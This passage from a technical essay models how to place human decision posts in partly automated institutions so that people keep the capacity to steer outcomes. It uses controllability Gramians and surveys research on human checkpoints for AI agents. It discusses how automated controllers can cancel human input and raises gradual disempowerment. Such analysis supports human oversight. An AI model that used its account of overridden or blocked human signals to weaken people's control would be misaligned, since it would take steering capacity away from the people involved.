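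Because A² = 0, the Gramian is BB′ + ABB′A′. Without new posts, it is the identity, with determinant 1. Post 1 raises the first diagonal entry to 2, so the determinant is 2. Post 2 raises the second entry to 3, with 1 from the base input, 1 from the new person and 1 from the signal that now arrives from unit 1. With both posts, the entries are 2 and 4, and the determinant is 8.

The determinant is 1 with neither post filled, 2 with only post 1, 3 with only post 2, and 8 with both. Submodularity would require 2 × 3 to be at least 8 × 1, so it fails here. Post 1 adds 0.69 to the log determinant on its own and 0.98 once post 2 is in place. The posts are complements because the second person has more to pass on when the first is there.

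The table compares this with three other arrangements and gives the determinant of the Gramian for each.

| What happens to unit 1's signal at unit 2 | No new post | Post 1 | Post 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always blocked | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| always passed on | 2 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| software blocks it, a person passes it on | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| software passes it on, a person blocks it | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

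In the first two rows, A is fixed and diminishing returns hold. The third row, which is the example above, takes its values from the first row while software runs unit 2 and from the second row once a person runs it. This switch produces the increasing returns.

The last row shows that adding a human post can also reduce steering capacity. With post 1 in place, replacing the software at unit 2 with a person who ignores unit 1 lowers the determinant from 6 to 4. That person gains influence, but everyone who was steering through unit 2 loses more. For example, a minister may have more influence over an agency whose software applies the minister's rules exactly than over one whose staff quietly disregard them.

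The trace is no longer modular either. In the third row's arrangement, it is 2 with neither post converted, 3 with only post 1, 4 with only post 2, and 6 with both, so converting post 1 adds 1 on its own but 2 after post 2. More generally, if no effect in the model is negative and each conversion only opens or strengthens links, the trace is a sum of products of link and input strengths. Increasing one factor of a product adds more when the other factors are larger, so the gain from converting a post never shrinks as other posts are converted.

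Greedy selection can then fail badly. Suppose complaints must pass through two automated filters to affect a service, and both filters discard them. A person in place of either filter would let them through, but replacing only one has no effect because the other still discards them. If people's existing influence on the outcome has Gramian 1 and the complaints would add 100, replacing both filters raises the log determinant by 4.62. Putting a person in a third post adds 0.1 to the Gramian directly, which raises the log determinant by 0.10. With a budget of two, greedy selection takes the third post first because neither filter offers any gain alone. It then has one choice left and can't replace both filters, so it ends with 2 per cent of the possible improvement.

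In a single agency, the designer can often avoid the problem by having a computer check every placement. There are 142,506 ways to choose 5 posts from 30, and each takes one Gramian calculation. There are about ten billion ways to choose 10 posts from 50, so the designer would have to rely on partial searches, such as trying pairs of posts along the same decision path.

### Which posts are worth having?

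When A is fixed, choosing posts by log determinant favours those with different effects. Suppose the benefits agency has four offices, the outcomes are their approval levels, and the Gramian of people's existing influence is the identity. A post that sets the central eligibility rule moves all four levels one unit each and raises the determinant from 1 to 5. A reviewer who moves one office's level one unit raises it to only 2. The agency appoints the rule-setter, then considers a second post.

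| Second post | Effects on the four offices | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| another rule-setter | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 9 |
| a reviewer in one office | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 9 |
| someone who shifts funds between offices | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 25 |

A second rule-setter adds no more steering capacity than a single local reviewer. The person who shifts funds can steer the offices in a new direction, because the rule-setter can only move them all together.

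Posts upstream of many outcomes are therefore good first choices, provided that their effects don't weaken too much along the way. If each office follows only part of the central rule and moves by w instead of 1, the rule-setter raises the determinant to 1 + 4w². When w is below ½, the local reviewer is the better choice. If only one office's results matter, the local reviewer is at least as good for any w up to 1.

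Automation further down the line may undo what people do. Let x be the agency's spending relative to its normal level. It drifts back to normal at rate 1, and an automated controller pulls it towards a target r with strength k:

ẋ = −x − k(x − r) + u.

Without the controller, a caseworker whose signal is u needs energy 2 to raise spending by one unit. With the controller at k = 9, the same change takes energy 20, because the controller treats the caseworker's effort as an error and corrects it. Someone who sets the target r needs only about 0.25, because the controller moves spending toward the target. This comparison assumes that changing the target by one unit takes as much effort as pushing spending by one unit. When an agency installs a strong automated controller, influence shifts from caseworkers to whoever sets the controller's goals, and adding caseworkers restores little of their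 influence.

This also suggests why aligned AI may not settle the argument about gradual disempowerment. Software can counteract what the people inside an institution try to do because it faithfully serves the institution's stated goals.

A placement also has to work when posts are vacant or staff are inattentive. Overlapping posts waste some of the budget in normal operation but can be worth having when one fails. Complementary posts are especially fragile. In the two-unit example, the determinant falls from 8 to 3 if post 1 is vacant. It falls to 2 if the person at unit 2 always approves the software's decision to block the signal, because that person then adds no signal and keeps the link closed. Before relying on such a pair, the agency should test whether each person acts independently.

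### Who holds the inputs?

The Gramian of all human-held inputs is the same whether one person holds every input or a thousand people hold one each. It therefore does not distinguish control shared by many people from control kept by a small group, which is a more likely outcome than the disempowerment of everyone, according to the Alignment Forum post.

Giving each group its own Gramian would reveal the difference. Suppose two groups each have a Gramian of 1 for a single outcome, and each of two new posts adds 3 to the Gramian of the group that gets it. If one group gets both posts, the Gramians are 7 and 1. If each group gets one, they are 4 and 4. The total is 8 either way, but the sum of the logarithms is 1.95 in the first case and 2.77 in the second, so maximising that sum would give each group one post.

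This sum is submodular when A is fixed, because each term is. If every candidate post already belongs to a particular group, greedy selection keeps its 63 per cent guarantee. If the designer also decides which group gets each post, the rule that no post can go to two groups lowers the guarantee to 50 per cent.

Separate Gramians still don't measure whether groups will cooperate. The energy x′W⁻¹x applies only if everyone whose input counts towards W follows one coordinated plan. Ten departments that could together move an agency to any state might instead cancel out each other's efforts. *Gradual Disempowerment*, quoted above, warns of this kind of collective failure. People may also respond strategically to the new posts, as they do in the models of social influence, and so change A.

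### Models that place human checks

Some researchers have used explicit models to decide where people should step in, though for goals other than steering capacity. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) models an AI agent that produces a piece of work in T stages, such as the sections of a paper. A person knows what the result should look like but can review the work at only K stages.

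In Luo and Ding's model, the agent's expected error grows with the number of stages since the last review. A review reduces the errors in the work since the previous one to a fixed fraction, and later reviews cost more than earlier ones. Luo and Ding show that the gaps between reviews should never get shorter as the work proceeds. If one gap is longer than the next and both end in a review, moving the review between them one stage earlier lowers the cost without increasing the total error.

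Luo and Ding tested the principle on agents that write literature reviews and build web pages, and report that the results support it. They also say that early feedback narrows what the agent might do later. But their proof doesn't use this benefit, because they assume that errors depend only on the time since the last review. If every review cost the same, the best schedule would make the gaps before the last review as even as possible. So early reviews are better in the model only because late ones cost more.

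Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, choose which *parts* of a decision to send to a person. An AI system scores every part cheaply, a person scores a few, and a statistical model combines the scores to predict the final result. When only one part goes to a person and the relationships are linear, its value is roughly

(relevance to the result)² × (variation in human scores that AI scores leave unexplained).

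A large gap between human and AI scores doesn't always justify human review. If the AI rates the originality of every paper exactly two points too high, subtracting two corrects the error, and a human score adds nothing. A human score may add a lot if the AI gives every paper the same rating while human ratings vary.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with ten aspects to score, such as originality and clarity. Human scores for three well-chosen aspects predicted a paper's average review score almost as accurately as human scores for all ten, with average errors differing by at most 0.013. However, a language model extracted the human scores from finished reviews, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice. The method also needs past cases with both AI and human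 scores, which an agency with a new process won't have.

Both models allocate scarce human attention, but neither measures how far people could move the outcome if they wanted something different. A human score can improve a prediction without changing any decision, and a person can have great influence over a process that is already easy to predict. An agency may therefore choose different posts for people depending on whether it wants accurate decisions or wants to remain steerable.

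Other work offers rules that don't involve solving an optimisation problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends placing human checkpoints where evidence shows that intervention can still change the outcome, which in the linear model means where the after-effects of b are large. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), which studies AI-assisted social science, has people approve each step before they see its results, so that the results can't influence their judgement. It did not observe how people behaved at these checkpoints. According to the literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), it is still an open question when to trigger human intervention, which cases to review first and who should review them.

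### What an institution would have to measure

The agency can estimate A and B directly by recording the state and everyone's inputs at regular intervals and running a regression. With 30 state variables and 10 human posts, each row of the equation has 40 unknowns, so the agency needs at least 40 periods of data. Collecting that much data monthly takes more than three years, and random noise makes it take longer, so the software will probably have changed before the agency has enough.

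Ordinary records may not be enough. If a manager always responds to the backlog in the same proportion, nobody can separate the manager's effect on later results from the backlog's own. The agency has to vary the signal for reasons unrelated to the state, for example by randomly choosing which weeks a post receives extra staff time.

Such an experiment makes it unnecessary to estimate all of A. Let h(τ) be the change in the outcomes τ periods after a unit push at a post. In discrete time, h(τ) = CA^τ b, and the post's contribution to the weighted Gramian is

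CW(b)C′ = the sum of h(τ)h(τ)′ over all delays τ.

So the agency can push at one post at a time, follow the outcomes until the effect has faded, and add up the results. It doesn't need to know what happens inside the software. This method works only for posts that exist or that the agency can try out, and only if the software stays the same for every placement.

Noise makes weak posts look better than they are, because the score sums squared estimates and squared errors are never negative. Suppose the agency follows one outcome for 20 weeks and each weekly estimate has a standard error of 0.1. A post with no effect would then score 0.2 on average. A post that changes the outcome by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in the first three weeks and not at all afterwards should score 0.35, but its estimated score would average 0.55. The agency can remove this bias by running two separate experiments and multiplying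 their estimates for each week, instead of squaring the estimates from one.

Converted posts take more work to test because the effect of converting one may depend on whether another is converted. To test a pair, the agency has to compare the outcomes with neither post converted, with each converted alone, and with both converted. Ten candidate posts form 45 pairs, and testing them all still wouldn't reveal a path with three filters that all have to open. A map of which systems can override or discard people's changes would help the agency choose which combinations to test.

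The agency also needs a common unit of effort for b. One unit could be a day of staff time, or the largest change that each person may make without further approval. The choice can alter the ranking, because doubling the strength of a post's input quadruples its Gramian. The Gramian for a board that meets four times a year should include only the periods in which the board can act.

C records which outcomes people want to be able to change, so no experiment can supply it. With the log determinant, the people choosing C need to agree only on which outcomes to include, because relative weights don't affect the ranking. If the agency includes average payment times but leaves out wrongly refused claims, a post that can only correct refusals will add nothing to the score.
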